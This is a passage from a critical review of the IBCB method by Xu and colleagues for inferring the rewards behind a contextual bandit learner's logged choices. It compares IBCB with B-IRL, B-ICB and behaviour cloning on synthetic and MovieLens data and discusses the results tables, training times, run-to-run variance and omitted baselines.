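These results also raise doubts that IBCB does well mainly because it models exploration. Its constraints include bonus terms for exploration with LinUCB but leave out exploration entirely with Thompson sampling. Yet on BT-Fitness, its lead over B-IRL is smaller with LinUCB (0.020 to 0.028) than with Thompson sampling (0.040 to 0.057). Much of IBCB's success may come from replacing the softmax likelihood with linear constraints. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by running IBCB on the LinUCB log without the bonus terms.

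### Training time

IBCB was 5.6 times as fast as B-IRL on this log. B-IRL spent most of its time on 20,000 sampling steps, which the observer doesn't need for a single best estimate. An ordinary optimiser would probably find the best-fitting vector in a few seconds. IBCB's time depends on how accurate a solution the observer wants. It fell from 7.3 to 1.5 seconds when Xu and colleagues assumed an α of 1.5 instead of 1.2 and the solver used a tolerance ten times looser.

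The speed advantage over B-ICB is much larger. B-ICB took 86 seconds on only 200 choices. Xu and colleagues estimate that its running time grows with the square of the log's length, so it would take about ten days on all 20,000.

### MovieLens

The MovieLens 100K data contain ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Xu and colleagues built the learner's log from the earlier half of the ratings and the test from the later half. At each step, the learner chose between the film the person rated and nine random ones. Each person-film pair has 50 features.

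| Learner | Method | OL-Fitness | BT-Fitness | Average reward | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Learner | 0.891 | 1 | 0.193 | – |
| | IBCB | 0.870 | **0.884** | 0.192 | 15.0 |
| | B-IRL | 0.830 | 0.864 | 0.189 | 43.7 |
| | B-ICB, 0.5% of the log | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.187 | 147.5 |
| | Behaviour cloning | – | 0.804 | 0.189 | 162.8 |
| Thompson sampling | Learner | 0.868 | 1 | 0.200 | – |
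| | IBCB | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.199 | 13.0 |
| | B-IRL | 0.851 | **0.870** | 0.199 | 47.0 |
| | B-ICB, 0.5% of the log | 0.721 | 0.759 | 0.196 | 145.4 |
| | Behaviour cloning | – | 0.801 | 0.198 | 192.8 |

For the Thompson sampler, B-IRL matches the final policy better than IBCB does, but the two earn the same reward. IBCB's OL-Fitness is close to the learner's, unlike on the synthetic data. This learner's exploration constant was 0.05 instead of 0.4, so it explored far less, and the length of the recovered vector probably mattered less.

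IBCB's lead in OL-Fitness with the LinUCB learner depends on the assumed α. At α = 0.6, the tested value closest to the learner's actual 0.4, IBCB scored 0.829, about the same as B-IRL's 0.830. An untuned temperature may similarly have lowered B-IRL's score. On the synthetic data, IBCB keeps most of its lead at α = 0.6, scoring 0.874 against 0.827.

BT-Fitness avoids this problem, and there IBCB's lead on MovieLens is 0.020.

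### Half the log, repeated contexts and shifted test data

Methods that model learning should have the greatest advantage when much of the log is exploration. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving every method only the first ten batches and comparing the results with the policy the learner reached after all twenty. The table gives BT-Fitness for the LinUCB learner, and its synthetic results are for rewards without noise.

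| Method | Synthetic, whole log | Synthetic, first half | Synthetic, shifted test | MovieLens, whole log | MovieLens, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCB | 0.856 | 0.775 | 0.834 | 0.884 | 0.821 |
| B-IRL | 0.828 | 0.718 | 0.802 | 0.864 | 0.784 |
| B-ICB, sampled | 0.800 | 0.695 | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.325 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.791 | 0.656 | 0.764 | 0.804 | 0.701 |

IBCB's lead over B-IRL roughly doubles on both datasets, from 0.028 to 0.057 on one and from 0.020 to 0.037 on the other. This is the best evidence in the paper that IBCB handles a novice's choices better, and it doesn't depend on the length of the recovered vector.

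A shortage of data is a simpler explanation for B-ICB's collapse on MovieLens than the one Xu and colleagues give, which is that B-ICB doesn't account for the learner's large exploratory steps early on. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, half the log leaves B-ICB with about 50 choices from which to estimate 50 weights. On the synthetic data, where it had about 100 choices for ten weights, it lost no more than B-IRL did.

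The repeated-contexts test, described with the baselines, was less informative. Between no copies and nine copied batches, cloning's BT-Fitness fell only from 0.781 to 0.776, and the scores of B-IRL and IBCB each changed by 0.001. The test may have added few new contradictions, because each arm's features hardly vary in the synthetic data and the original log already contains many near-repeats.

For the shifted test, Xu and colleagues raised the average features of the first arm from 1 to 1.4 after training. All the methods lost between 0.022 and 0.027, so IBCB stayed ahead but was not noticeably more robust. These losses are odd because the first arm was already the best, and the shift doubles its lead over the second, which should make the right choice easier.

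Xu and colleagues also varied the batch size on MovieLens while keeping the total number of choices fixed. IBCB's lead over B-IRL on OL-Fitness was 0.017 with batches of 500, 0.040 with 1,000 and 0.035 with 2,000. More frequent updates helped B-IRL, whose score rose from 0.816 with the largest batches to 0.845 with the smallest. A learner that updates more often makes fewer of its choices with a poor early policy.

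### What the batched comparison leaves out

The experiments did not test B-ICB fairly, because random sampling breaks the sequence it is meant to model. By the last batch, the learner had learned from 19,000 rewards, but the synthetic sample included only about 190 earlier choices, so B-ICB would make the learner's beliefs about ten times too wide. B-ICB also assumes that the learner updates after every choice.

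On MovieLens, Xu and colleagues also had to change the algorithm because some of its matrices had no inverse. They used an approximate inverse and left out a determinant. They didn't run B-IRL on the same small samples, so we can't tell how much of B-ICB's deficit comes from the method. On the synthetic data, B-ICB scored rather well for a method with a hundredth of the data.

IBCB, by contrast, had the whole log and the learner's type. Xu and colleagues also set its solver tolerance and the constant ε separately for some combinations of learner and dataset, without saying how they chose these values. An observer of a real recommender may not know which kind of learner produced the log, so it would be useful to test IBCB with the wrong type.

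The most important omission is a baseline trained only on late data. On the synthetic data, B-IRL's BT-Fitness rose by 0.110 when it was trained on the whole log instead of only the first half. To match IBCB, it would need to gain another 0.028 from dropping the first half. On MovieLens, these figures are 0.080 and 0.020. Nobody has shown that B-IRL would gain this much, but late choices are clearly much more useful to it than early ones.

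Xu and colleagues came close to running this baseline in one MovieLens test, where they fitted B-IRL to each of the 20 batches separately and averaged the results. OL-Fitness rose slightly, from 0.830 to 0.835. However, averaging gives the first batch as much weight as the last, so the early choices still influence the result. They could have scored the fit to the last batch on its own without any further training.

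Several of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. The table below shows IBCB's lead over B-IRL, with the published ± values read as standard deviations over five independent runs.

| Comparison | IBCB's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, LinUCB without noise, OL-Fitness | 0.055 | 7.2 |
| Synthetic, LinUCB without noise, BT-Fitness | 0.028 | 5.2 |
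| Synthetic, LinUCB without noise, average reward | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| MovieLens, LinUCB, BT-Fitness | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| MovieLens, Thompson sampling, OL-Fitness | 0.009 | 0.7 |
| MovieLens, Thompson sampling, BT-Fitness | −0.026 | −1.5 |

Only the first two leads are clear. B-IRL's win on MovieLens and IBCB's narrow lead on OL-Fitness for the same learner could both be due to chance. The methods in each run learned from the same log, so the differences between them within runs might be more consistent than this calculation assumes, but the paper doesn't report those differences.

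### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated either benchmark. Hüyük and colleagues published their code, but the only outside test of B-ICB is in the IBCB paper, which used a sampled version of the method. Xu and colleagues posted that paper in March 2024, revised it in April 2025, and published a journal version in January 2026.

The March 2026 study of suffix imitation by Kong and colleagues cites the B-ICB and IBCB papers but runs neither method. Two of its three authors also worked on IBCB. Its simulated LinUCB learner updates after every choice, which IBCB can handle as batches of one, so a direct comparison between suffix imitation and IBCB would need no new theory. B-ICB could be included too if the logs had about 500 choices, as in the liver benchmark.
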